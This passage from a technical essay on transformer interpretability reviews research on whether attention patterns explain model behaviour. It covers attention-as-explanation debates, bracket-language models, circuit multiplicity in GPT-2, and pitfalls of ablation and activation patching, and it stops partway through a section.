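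Most of their models were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word in both directions and keep a vector $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer averages these vectors with weights $\alpha_t$, and the output weights $\theta$ turn the average into a probability:

$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

Jain and Wallace kept the vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights. They shuffled the weights at random, and they also searched, for each text, for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the model attended mainly to "waste" and gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Weights that favoured "was" gave the same probability. For many texts, the search found weights whose difference from the originals was close to 0.69, the maximum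 on the measure used. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few highly informative words seem to determine the prediction.

Such weights are unsurprising, because an average film review in the data has 179 words, which gives 179 weights to adjust and only one number to preserve. The vector for "was" can also contain information about "waste", because the recurrent network has already mixed the words together. Jain and Wallace suspected this mixing was the problem. With a simpler network that processes each word separately, the rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of importance rose from 0.37 to about 0.65 on film reviews.

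Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the altered weights don't belong to any trained model. An attention layer computes its weights from the text, using parameters learned with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace instead set the weights directly, and there may be no single set of parameters that would produce all of them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

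They therefore trained a complete adversary, a new network $a$ that had to match the predictions of the original network $b$ while attending differently. It minimised

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\Vert\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term measures how far the predictions differ, and the second rewards differences in attention. They also froze the attention weights and used them to weight the words in a simple network that processes each word separately, to test whether the weights pick out useful words.

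| | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent network, uniform attention | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Adversary ($\lambda = 0.001$) | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, original network's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
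| Simple network, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

*F1 scores, which combine precision and recall; 1 is perfect.*

On full film reviews, the adversary classified as well as the original even though its attention was very different (0.615 on the scale, out of a maximum of 0.69). This supports Jain and Wallace, because a real trained model attends differently and behaves the same. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that the result should worry anyone who wants attention to provide the one true explanation.

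But in the simple network, the adversary's weights did worse than uniform weights on both sets of film reviews, while the original's did better than uniform weights on all four datasets. Ordinary training had taught the original to attend to informative words, and the adversary presumably used its recurrent layer to move information from those words to wherever it attended. The results on medical records are less clear. On anaemia, the adversary's weights did as well as the original's, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute partly to the two sets of weights being more alike there. On diabetes, the adversary's weights did better than uniform weights and worse than the original's, but an adversary this different from the original had already become less accurate itself. Retraining the original with eight random seeds also showed that attention weights normally vary somewhat without an adversary.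 For patients without diabetes, they varied considerably from seed to seed.

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, attribute the field's later move from looking at attention to ablating heads partly to this dispute. The findings don't transfer directly to transformers, because the classifiers studied had one attention layer just before the output, whereas a transformer has many heads, MLPs between attention layers, and a residual stream that bypasses them all.

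### Spare freedom in a transformer head

A transformer head has a similar freedom on long texts, as Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. Everything a head can write lies in a space of at most $d_h$ dimensions, the width of the head. If it attends over more than $d_h + 1$ tokens, there is always some set of changes $\delta_j$ to the attention weights, not all zero, for which

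$$\sum_j \delta_j\, x_j W_{OV} = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j \delta_j = 0$$

Adding a small multiple of these changes to the attention weights keeps every weight positive and their sum at one, and leaves the head's output unchanged. For example, suppose a one-dimensional head sees three tokens, for which its OV circuit produces 0, 1 and 2. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give an output of 1.

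BERT's heads are 64 dimensions wide, so a paragraph is long enough for different attention weights to produce the same output. Brunner and colleagues removed the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and called the rest "effective attention". Its correlation with the raw weights fell as texts got longer. The raw weights peak on BERT's separator token in the middle layers, but effective attention does not, which agrees with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that this token contributes little. Effective attention can be negative, which makes it awkward to read as a share. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a version that remains a probability distribution.

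Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies to this proof too. The alternative weights exist mathematically, but the head's QK circuit might never produce them. Better evidence would come from transformers that learn different patterns on their own.

### What a bracket model needs from attention

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) provide this evidence in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*. They studied small transformers that generate balanced strings with several types of bracket, such as "[()]" but not "([)]". The set of these strings is called a Dyck language. The models predict the next bracket, whereas Redwood Research's classifier judged whether finished strings with one type of bracket were balanced.

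The textbook method uses a stack. It adds each opening bracket to the top and removes it when the matching closing bracket arrives, so the top is always the most recent bracket still open. After "[()", the top is "[", so if a closing bracket comes next, it must be "]". One would therefore expect an attention head to attend to the last unmatched opening bracket. Earlier researchers had seen such stack-like patterns in trained models and shown that models using these patterns can solve the task.

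Wen and colleagues asked what the task actually requires of attention. They considered two-layer models in which the first layer gives each bracket a vector that depends only on its type and its depth, the number of brackets open at that point. Let $o$ and $c$ be the vectors for an opening bracket and its partner, and let $q$ and $q'$ be the vectors for any two closing brackets that leave something open. Their balance condition on the second layer is

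$$(q - q')\, W_{QK}\, (o - c)^\top = 0$$

This means that the head's scores for an opening bracket and its partner differ by the same amount whichever closing bracket the head attends from. The opening bracket therefore always gets $r$ times its partner's attention weight, where $r$ is fixed. If the OV circuit gives the partner a vector that is $r$ times as long as the opening bracket's and points the opposite way, the two contributions cancel.

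They need to cancel because a matched pair has no bearing on what comes next. Suppose we insert $\beta$ extra copies of "()" into a string whose last open bracket is "[". The next closing bracket must still be "]". If each pair left a residue $u$ in the head's output, and the rest of the string contributed $v$, the output after normalisation would be

$$\frac{v + \beta u}{\lVert v + \beta u \rVert} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{u}{\lVert u \rVert} \quad \text{as } \beta \text{ grows}$$

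With enough pairs, the residue outweighs $v$, and the information about whether "[" or "(" is still open is lost. A model that is correct at every length therefore needs $u = 0$. For models trained on strings of limited length, Wen and colleagues prove an approximate version in which the residue must be small and shrinks as the training strings get longer.

Nothing in the condition requires the head to attend to the last unmatched bracket. Even uniform attention satisfies it, because all the scores are equal. On "[()", the head could add up these contributions:

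| Token | [ | ( | ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | + "square, depth 1" | + "round, depth 2" | − "round, depth 2" |

Only "square, depth 1" is left, and the MLP can use it to identify "]" as the correct closing bracket. If several brackets are open, the sum contains one vector for each, and the MLP uses the deepest. As in Redwood's classifier, the contrast between opening and closing brackets comes from the OV circuit. The model needs a start token, since "[" and "[[" would otherwise have the same average.

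Wen and colleagues' proof uses a six-layer MLP after the attention, far deeper than usual. But in practice, models they trained with attention fixed to be uniform were also over 99% accurate.

### What the trained bracket models did

Models could still tend to learn the stack-like solution even though others exist, so Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer and did not constrain their attention patterns. The strings had two types of bracket, nested up to four levels deep, and fewer than 28 brackets. Every model chose the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time. Most of their second-layer patterns were not stack-like, and these patterns changed with the learning rate, the position encoding and the random starting weights.

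To measure the variation, they trained 40 models from different starting weights and compared their attention patterns on a string of 16 brackets. The sum of squared differences between two models' patterns averaged 2.20 with position encoding and 2.27 without it, not far below the 2.85 for random patterns. When they fixed the first layer to a simple encoding of bracket type and depth, the average fell to 0.24. Much of the variation therefore seems to depend on letting the first layer vary.

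The models also behaved alike only on strings similar to those in training. On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, they were much less accurate, and among models with the fixed first layer, those that violated the balance condition more tended to do worse. Wen and colleagues then penalized models during training for changing a prediction when matched brackets were added to the front of the string. This reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long strings. Models that behave alike on short strings may therefore compute somewhat different things. The degree of balance violation, which helped to distinguish them, depends on both the attention scores and the vectors that the head writes, so it can't be determined from the attention pattern alone.

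Tidy patterns can also mislead. Wen and colleagues trained other models to copy a string of brackets. Copying a bracket requires no information from any other position, because the residual stream already carries each token from the input to the output. Yet in a one-layer model with over 90% accuracy, the head attended to closing brackets, which looks like a meaningful rule. A four-layer model with over 96% accuracy had several patterns of this kind, none related to copying. Someone who saw only the plots might have thought these models had learned something about how brackets pair up.

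We therefore can't deduce a model's attention pattern from the fact that it handles brackets correctly, or its algorithm from one pattern. The model may still be possible to understand. Despite their title, Wen and colleagues say their results don't contradict circuit-level work on a particular trained model. They object to methods that examine one component in isolation. They show only that interpretable patterns can be uncommon in this setting, and a language model with many heads, trained on ordinary text, may behave differently.

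### Retraining a language model

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, looked for the same variation in small language models, up to the size of GPT-2 small. They trained most designs 50 times, starting from different random weights. For each head, they found the head with the most similar attention patterns in the same layer of another run, and averaged that similarity over runs.

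In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was close to 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth, so a first-layer pattern found in one training run will probably appear in the next. These scores somewhat overstate the similarity, because each head is compared with its best available match, and two heads that both put their spare attention on the first token will look alike whatever else they do. Similarity also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, particularly in the middle layers.

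Part of the instability comes from training. Switching to the AdamW optimiser, which keeps the weights from growing too large, made the attention patterns in deeper models noticeably more consistent and barely changed their perplexity. Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream was more consistent across runs than the attention patterns. They used a different similarity measure for the residual stream, so the size of the gap doesn't mean much, but the finding fits the idea that different heads can together produce much the same result.

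The same type of head can also appear in different locations. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracked previous-token heads in Pythia models. These heads tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps regardless of random seed, but their location varied considerably between seeds and even more between models.

### Several explanations of one model

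Even a single trained model can have several explanations that pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every possibility. One network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute this as "A or B, but not both", for example, or as "A without B, or B without A".

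The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly by themselves, and on average about 536 consistent ways to label the neurons of each one as logic gates. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms passed a test that involved swapping internal values, and the researchers found 159 ways to map them onto the network.

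These were ordinary MLPs with no attention, and such a simple task puts few constraints on an explanation. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as gates were added, up to about four. They also point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation.

The problem does appear in GPT-2, however. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a task where the model reads two names and then completes a sentence like "Mary gave a bottle of milk to" with the other name. They searched for small sets of connections between heads and MLPs that could do the task with every other connection set to zero, and penalised reusing connections the search had already found. Two of the resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both chose the right name every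 time. They shared 96 connections, 4.1% of all those in either circuit. Across 20 searches, 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

One very small circuit picks the right name 86.7% of the time with three connections: from the input to the first MLP, from there to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. Head 7 is the copy suppression head, which normally attends to earlier copies of whatever the model is about to predict. In this circuit its query and key inputs are zero, so all its scores are equal and its attention is uniform. It probably still works because the wrong name occurs twice in the sentence and the right name once, so a head that lowers the logit of every token it attends to lowers the wrong name's logit more. The same head can therefore favour the right name with two very different attention patterns.

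Chen and colleagues conclude that the circuits are real and causally relevant, but that none of them is *the* mechanism. Their evidence is weaker for their other claim, that all these mechanisms are active while the model runs normally. Their search tunes thousands of on-off switches until the remaining network does the task, which could create a new solution instead of revealing one the model uses. As an extreme case, Wen and colleagues proved that deleting the right weights from a large enough random transformer can make it imitate any given smaller one. The search may have created the small circuit, since that circuit works by forcing a head into a pattern it doesn't normally have.

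The number of acceptable circuits also falls when they have to reproduce more of the model's predictions. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues first required circuits only to choose the right one of two names, and the two least similar circuits shared 6% of their connections. When circuits had to match GPT-2's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the least similar pair shared 34%.

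How finely a circuit divides the model also matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits made of whole components with circuits made of single MLP neurons. The component circuits were largely the same across examples of a task, but they consisted mostly of the same MLPs for every task, and ablating one task's circuit damaged an unrelated task about as much as its own. A circuit can therefore be stable and still reveal little about the task. The neuron circuits were specific to their task, but only a small fraction of the neurons recurred across examples, so a circuit found on one prompt may describe little beyond that prompt.

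## What tests should a hypothesis about a layer pass before it is accepted?

The textbook explanation of the induction circuit did badly when Redwood Research tested it on one model with causal scrubbing, the swapping method it also used on the bracket classifier. The model showed the two expected attention patterns, and the explanation is among the best established for any mechanism in language models, so a researcher might reasonably have accepted it without further tests.

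The model had two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. The team identified the heads by looking at their attention patterns. On the text "Mrs. Dursley, Mr. Dursley, Dudley Dursley", two heads in the second layer, the induction heads, attended to the token after an earlier copy of the current one, and a head in the first layer attended mostly to the previous token. The team then measured the model's loss on web text, at tokens where induction tends to help. It was 0.160 for the intact model and 0.213 when the two induction heads ran on an unrelated text. The increase shows that these heads matter, but not where they get their information.

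The textbook account claims that the queries depend only on the current token, the keys only on what the previous-token head copied, and the values only on the token at the attended position. To test a claim, the team kept the source it names, replaced everything else that feeds the queries, keys or values it concerns with the equivalent from an unrelated text, and measured how much of the 0.053 gap in loss the model still recovered.

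| Account of the induction heads' inputs | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook circuit | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys can also use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves the previous-token head and the "copy" heads untouched | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
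| Treats the "copy" heads as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

In every row, the combined score is within two points of the product of the other three (for example, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36). An account can therefore lose most of the effect even when each of its claims scores at least 0.5 on its own.

The first refinement accounts for many first-layer heads putting some attention on the current token. This changes the token's vector in a predictable way, and the induction heads have presumably adapted during training to the changed version. The second refinement accounts for matches longer than one token. For example, when "Dursley" is split into "D", "urs" and "ley", both "D" and "urs" match the earlier occurrence, which is stronger evidence that "ley" comes next than a single match would be.

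The third refinement came from looking at the first layer again. At least two of its heads attend to every copy of the current token, wherever it is in the text. From the last " Democratic" in a passage, one of them attends to all the earlier ones. This looks nothing like a head that attends to its own position, but it has the same effect. In the first layer of this model, the values depend only on the token, so if $C$ is the set of positions that hold the same token as position $i$, and all the attention goes there,

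$$h_i = \sum_{j \in C} a_{ij}\, e_j W_{OV} = e_i W_{OV} \sum_{j \in C} a_{ij} = e_i W_{OV}$$

The earlier accounts used attention patterns taken from other texts, where the copies are in different places, so these heads attended to the wrong tokens. Leaving the heads untouched raised the score to 91%, but made the account vaguer by omitting what they do. In the last version, the heads act as if they attended only to the current token. This version recovers 86%, and I consider it the better explanation despite its lower score.

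The attention plots had identified the right heads but were a poor guide to those heads' inputs. Other tests can find such gaps, but each can also mislead.

### The indirect-object circuit

Researchers have tried most of these tests on one circuit in GPT-2 small, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out for sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model prefers "Mary" to "John" in 99.3% of such sentences. Their explanation involves 26 attention heads and has three main steps:

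1. At the second "John", several heads attend to the first "John" or to the token after it, and record that the name is a repeat.
2. Four "S-inhibition" heads attend from the end of the prompt to the second "John" and bring this record to the final position.
3. The record enters the queries of the "name mover" heads and turns their attention away from "John". They attend to "Mary" and copy it.

The evidence for the name movers goes well beyond their attention pattern. They give the right name an average attention weight of 0.59. To see what they write, Wang and colleagues applied the heads' OV circuits to the vectors of many names. In over 95% of cases, the name itself was among the five tokens the output favoured most, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

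### Predictions on new inputs

The easiest test is to run the model on inputs for which the hypothesis and its closest alternative make different predictions, as with the list of years that revealed the cut-off at 1986.

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) compared two induction heads in the same layer of GPT-2 small, 5.1 and 5.5, which look alike on passages with long repeats. When only one token matched the earlier text, head 5.5 had an induction score of about 0.7 and head 5.1 scored below 0.3. With two or more matching tokens, head 5.1 rose above 0.7. They then took real passages with a longer match and changed one of the matching tokens. Head 5.1's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43.

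Wang and colleagues used their circuit to design sentences that should confuse the model. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause mistakes. When they inserted "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, the model preferred the wrong answer, "John", 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length wasn't the cause.

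The model's mistake on these sentences supports the general idea that it detects repeated names. It is much weaker evidence about the 26 heads, because any mechanism that avoids repeated names would make the same mistake. Wang and colleagues also concede that someone could have found these sentences without knowing about the circuit.

### What to put in place of an ablated output

An ablation needs a replacement value, and the three common choices remove different things.

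| Replacement | What it removes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything, including any constant part that later layers rely on | Later layers may receive values far outside their normal range |
| Average over a set of inputs | Whatever varies across the set | Information that is the same across the set survives |
| Value from another input (resampling) | The connection between the output and the current input | The new value may carry misleading information |

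The choice of inputs to average over can affect the result. Every sentence in this task repeats a name, so an average over these sentences still contains the information that a name is repeated, and heads that detect the repeat could look unimportant. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with three different names, and did so within each sentence template to preserve the grammar.

Averages can also be unrealistic. If a head writes $v$ when the repeated name comes first and $-v$ when it comes second, and both orders occur equally often, its average output is zero, which it never writes. Resampling always gives a value the head does produce, but half the time it has the wrong sign, which can do more damage than removing the signal. Resampling several components from different inputs can also create a combination that never occurs, as probably happened with the bracket classifier's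 false alarms.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices researchers make in an ablation experiment. They choose what value to substitute, how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components or the connections between them, and which token positions to ablate. They also choose whether to damage a normal run or repair a damaged one, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything else. No two of the circuit studies it compares made the same six choices, so a score of 87% in one study and 80% in another doesn't show which circuit is better.

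### Heads that compensate

When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the difference between the two names' logits fell by only 5%, though they had expected the model to fail. Other heads had begun to copy the right name, and they labelled the eight most important ones "backup name movers". Only four of these had behaved much like name movers before the ablation. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model learned this redundancy because its training randomly switched off parts of the network, but they didn't test the idea. McDougall and colleagues later traced part of the effect to the copy suppression heads.

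Likewise, the model could do the task without any one of the later MLPs, but it failed when all of them were ablated together. Because the first MLP was the only one that was necessary on its own, ablating them one at a time might have suggested that only the first matters.

An ablation with no effect is weak evidence that a component does nothing, because other components may compensate for its loss. Ablating groups of components helps, but there are too many possible groups to try them all. For a head near the output, a better option is to measure its direct effect on the logits while keeping the other heads' outputs fixed at their original values, so they can't compensate.

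### Following a single path

Wang and colleagues measured such direct effects with path patching, which changes a head's output only for chosen receivers. To find out what controls the name movers' attention, they did the following for every earlier head:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three random names, and save the heads' outputs.
2. Recompute the name movers' queries on the original sentence, using the head's output from the other version. Keep the outputs of all other heads fixed.
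3. Give the name movers these queries, run the rest of the model normally and measure the change in the logits.

Only four heads had a large effect through this path. When Wang and colleagues patched all four together, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". This result explains the difference in attention, which the plots only showed. They then repeated the procedure one step further back and found that the four heads' values mattered most, while their queries had no significant effect.

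Testing queries, keys and values separately shows which kind of link connects two heads. Like the experiments on "po" + "or" and "err" + "or", it relies on patching, so it can't detect anything that is the same in both runs. Wang and colleagues also didn't test the name movers' keys, arguing that "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its keys to contain much information about the task. That argument was reasonable, but the omission turned out to matter.

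Results from an independent method support the links they did test. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, traced credit for the prediction backwards through a single run, without changing anything. The S-inhibition heads had a median rank of 1 among the inputs to the name movers' queries, but only 10 among the inputs to their keys. First-layer components also got a lot of credit, but they got just as much on matched sentences where no name repeats, so they seem to contribute something fixed to every prediction. Without that comparison, a researcher could easily have taken an early head's high score as evidence that it helps with the task.

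### Necessary and sufficient

A set of heads is necessary if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if the behaviour persists when everything else is ablated. Wang and colleagues' circuit did fairly well on sufficiency, keeping 87% of the model's logit difference (3.10 out of 3.56) when every other head was replaced by its average.

But a sufficient circuit may be only part of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and gives the right answer if either works. Each one is sufficient, and neither is necessary. To detect this, Wang and colleagues compared the circuit $C$ with the whole model $M$ after removing the same heads $K$ from both:

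$$\text{incompleteness} = \big|\, F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \,\big|$$

Here $F$ is the average logit difference. If $C$ is one of the two identical circuits and $K$ is all of $C$, removing $K$ leaves nothing of $C$, but the model still works because the other circuit remains, so the score is high.

The circuit passed the test for randomly chosen heads and for whole classes of heads, where the scores were low. It failed when the team searched for the worst case and found sets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. A simpler circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, compared with 0.46 for the complete explanation. Judged on sufficiency alone, the simpler circuit would have looked better, even though it left out more of what the team had found.

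Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, looked for necessary and sufficient heads across a whole model. They multiplied each head's output by a gate $G$ between 0 and 1, and trained only the gates to predict the right text. They did this twice, with a slight push towards 1 and then towards 0:

| Gate when pushed towards 1 | Gate when pushed towards 0 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Facilitating: the task needs the head |
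| Low | Low | Interfering: the task goes better without it |
| High | Low | Irrelevant: the push decides |

The labels predicted the effect of switching the heads on and off, but they depended heavily on the random seed. On grammar tasks in four Llama 3 models, 68–73% of heads were facilitating in at least one of ten runs, but at most 1.5% were in all ten. On maths problems, 18–38% were facilitating in every run. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sufficient sets of heads with little overlap, and that a head's role depends on which others are active.

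This is consistent with the backup name movers, though some of the variation may come from how the gates were trained. Setting a gate to 0 is also a zero ablation, so it has the usual problems of zero ablation. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that the method finds heads that matter but doesn't explain what they compute.

Even a complete circuit found in one model may not carry over to another. In *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, Muşat (2024) trained three 12-layer transformers, with one head per layer, to follow chains of linked symbols. He worked out each circuit from the attention maps and checked it with ablations. All three models began by linking the two symbols in each pair, but their circuits differed greatly after that.

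### Patching a direction can create an effect

Researchers often look for a single direction that carries the information of interest, rather than patching a whole vector. They commonly train the direction so that patching it changes the model's answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching such a direction can change the answer even if the model never uses that direction in normal operation.

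Their toy network turns an input $x$ into three internal values and then returns $x$:

$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The network uses only $h_3$. The output ignores $h_1$, and $h_2$ could affect the output but is always zero. Now patch the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1:

| | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output |
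|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The output is exactly what a successful patch should give, although the patch didn't change $h_3$. The difference in $h_1$ has set $h_2$ to a value it never has in normal use.

Patching a direction in an MLP's neuron activity can change the model's predictions largely because of a part of the direction that the MLP's output ignores. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the MLP's output. In the layer 8 MLP (counting from zero), Makelov and colleagues trained a direction to represent which name came first. Patching it reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. Patching the whole MLP should have reduced it at least as much, but increased it slightly. When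 they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output ignores, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

The same experiment can also appear to show a large effect or almost none, depending on the metric. The patch that reduced the logit difference by 46.7% changed which name the model preferred in only 4.2% of cases.

Makelov and colleagues suggest that editing a fact works at almost any layer because the edit can activate a dormant direction, whether or not the layer stores the fact. Others dispute this interpretation because the direction and the rest of the MLP might both carry the information and normally cancel each other out.

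Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, checked how often a trained direction has a larger effect than the whole vector. In maps of six small models, this happened at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of a vector's parts add up:

$$\text{effect of whole} \approx \text{effect of direction} + \text{effect of the rest}$$

If the direction moves the output by 3 units and the whole vector moves it by 1, the rest of the vector must move it back by 2. Training that rewards larger effects will select directions that the rest of the vector counteracts, so a larger effect doesn't necessarily mean the direction is a cleaner version of the concept. Just before the output, directions trained this way typically had 1.6 to 3 times the effect of the whole vector, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match a target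 effect, their effects were typically within 3% of the target.

Patching a trained direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole vector at the same position, and much of the excess comes from changes in attention. In a film review, patching the whole vector at one verb had 9% of the effect of changing the entire review, while patching a trained direction there had 86%. The direction made later heads attend to the verb more than usual. Across all locations, freezing the attention patterns removed 58% of the excess but kept 90% of the effect of patching whole vectors. So a patch can make a position look important by making later heads attend to it more. Comparing the patch with a whole-vector patch and repeating it with frozen attention would reveal this.

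### Behaviour on ordinary text

Most circuit studies use a narrow set of prompts, so they can miss a polysemantic head's other functions. Kissane and colleagues examined the main features written by each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. The top ten features were all closely related in only 14 heads, so about 90% of heads probably do at least two different things. This estimate relied on human judgement, but they checked one case without using features. Head 10.2 mattered more than any other head in its layer both for copying digits in text like "Image 2/8... Image 5/8" and for completing web addresses.

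The indirect-object circuit contains an example too, since its induction heads help to locate the repeated name instead of continuing a repeated sequence.

Testing a hypothesis on ordinary text can hide a rare behaviour, because the results are averaged over millions of tokens. Redwood Research tested its induction heads only at tokens where induction tends to help, which made the effect visible but limited the explanation to those tokens. It seems best to test on both ordinary text and selected tokens, and to state which text the claim covers.

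### Comparison with random heads

Ablating a hundred heads will probably damage a model whichever heads they are. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, show how much the choice of comparison matters. They studied heads that attend to the relevant part of an image in models that process both images and text. Researchers usually find these heads by ranking attention patterns, then test them by either forcing them to attend to a chosen part of the image or stopping them from attending to the image at all.

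Kadir and Sonntag applied both tests to Qwen3-VL-8B, using 12 versions of the ranking. For each version, they compared the top 100 heads with random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer.

- **Forcing attention.** They directed the heads to the picture with the right answer, then to a wrong one, and compared the probability of the right answer. No selected set did significantly better than its random sets. One scored 0.148, and its random sets averaged 0.147. Single random sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to 0.84.
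- **Blocking attention.** The two best sets lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.116 and 0.126 more on a relevant image than on an irrelevant one. Their random sets averaged about zero, and none of 250 came close.

Two earlier studies had each used a single random set for comparison. If $b$ of $R$ random sets score at least as high as the selected one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

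With one random set, this can't be lower than 0.5, however impressive the selected heads look. With 20 it can reach 0.048.

The results also give reason for caution about ranking heads by attention. Using different tokens' attention for the ranking, such as the last prompt token's instead of the question's, typically replaced about half of the top 100 heads. In this model, neither the sets based on the last token nor the 100 heads that attended most to the image overall (score −0.002) were more necessary than random sets.

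The strength of the intervention may partly explain the negative result for forced attention. The intervention effectively made the heads ignore the rest of the image. In a small pilot with a weaker version, some selected sets seemed to do better than random ones.

### A circuit that passed and still needed revision

Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads carry two signals, the repeated name and something about its position. The position signal was stronger, but they couldn't determine what it was. The obvious guess is that it records where the name first appears, or how far back that is.

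Two years later, Kissane and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to split the output of one of the layers with induction heads into features. Three features mattered for the task. They were active at a repeated name, and they differed in whether the name had earlier come before or after "and". To test this without the autoencoder, they patched the attention outputs of both induction layers at the second "John", using two kinds of altered sentence:

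| Change to the sentence | Logit difference retained |
|---|---|
| New names, extra text at the start and extra text between the two uses of the repeated name | 93% |
| "and" becomes "alongside" | 43% |

*Relative to zeroing these outputs.*

Changing one word did far more damage than changing the names and all the distances. The model mainly tracks which side of "and" the name is on.

The earlier tests couldn't have found this, because in the original sentences the first name always comes before "and", and the second after it. Any experiment that swaps the order of the names also swaps their relation to "and". The attention patterns don't distinguish the two cases either, since the induction heads attend the same way in both.

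The team also found that the name movers' keys contain information about whether a name follows "and", which Wang and colleagues hadn't tested. When the correct name comes second, the S-inhibition heads work partly by increasing attention to it, so even the label "S-inhibition" is incomplete.

The new account may need revision too. A signal based only on "and" should have lost more than 57% when "and" was removed, unless the model treats "alongside" similarly. Most of the original circuit still holds, including where Wang and colleagues said the heads attend and how they said the heads are linked. But even a well-tested circuit diagram does not necessarily show what information passes between the heads.

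### The least evidence for each claim

| Claim | Least evidence that supports it | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| **Where the head looks** | Attention patterns on varied text, including cases where the hypothesis predicts attention but the head might not attend | Exceptions that the strongest examples leave out |
| **What the head moves** | The OV circuit applied to the vectors the head really reads, or value patches between inputs that differ only in the information in question | Positions that hold more than their own token, and properties that always occur together |
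| **Whether the model uses it** | An ablation or path patch that changes the behaviour, with a realistic replacement value and many random heads from the same layers for comparison | General damage and effects that the patch itself creates |
| **What algorithm the layer carries out** | Evidence for the three claims above, separate tests of each link, and correct predictions on inputs where rival algorithms disagree | Different algorithms that give the same answers on the original inputs |

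## When is an attention pattern sufficient evidence?

An attention pattern is sufficient evidence of which positions a head attended to on a given input, because it measures this directly. An ablation would add no further evidence for that claim. For the stronger claims in the table above, a pattern is normally only initial evidence, though it sometimes nearly establishes what a head does. A pattern can also predict a model's behaviour without explaining it.

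### When a pattern nearly settles what a head does

Suppose a head gives the previous token a weight of $1-\varepsilon$ and spreads the remaining $\varepsilon$ over other positions. Write $v_j = x_j W_{OV}$ for the vector its OV circuit produces from position $j$. The head's output is then close to $v_{i-1}$:

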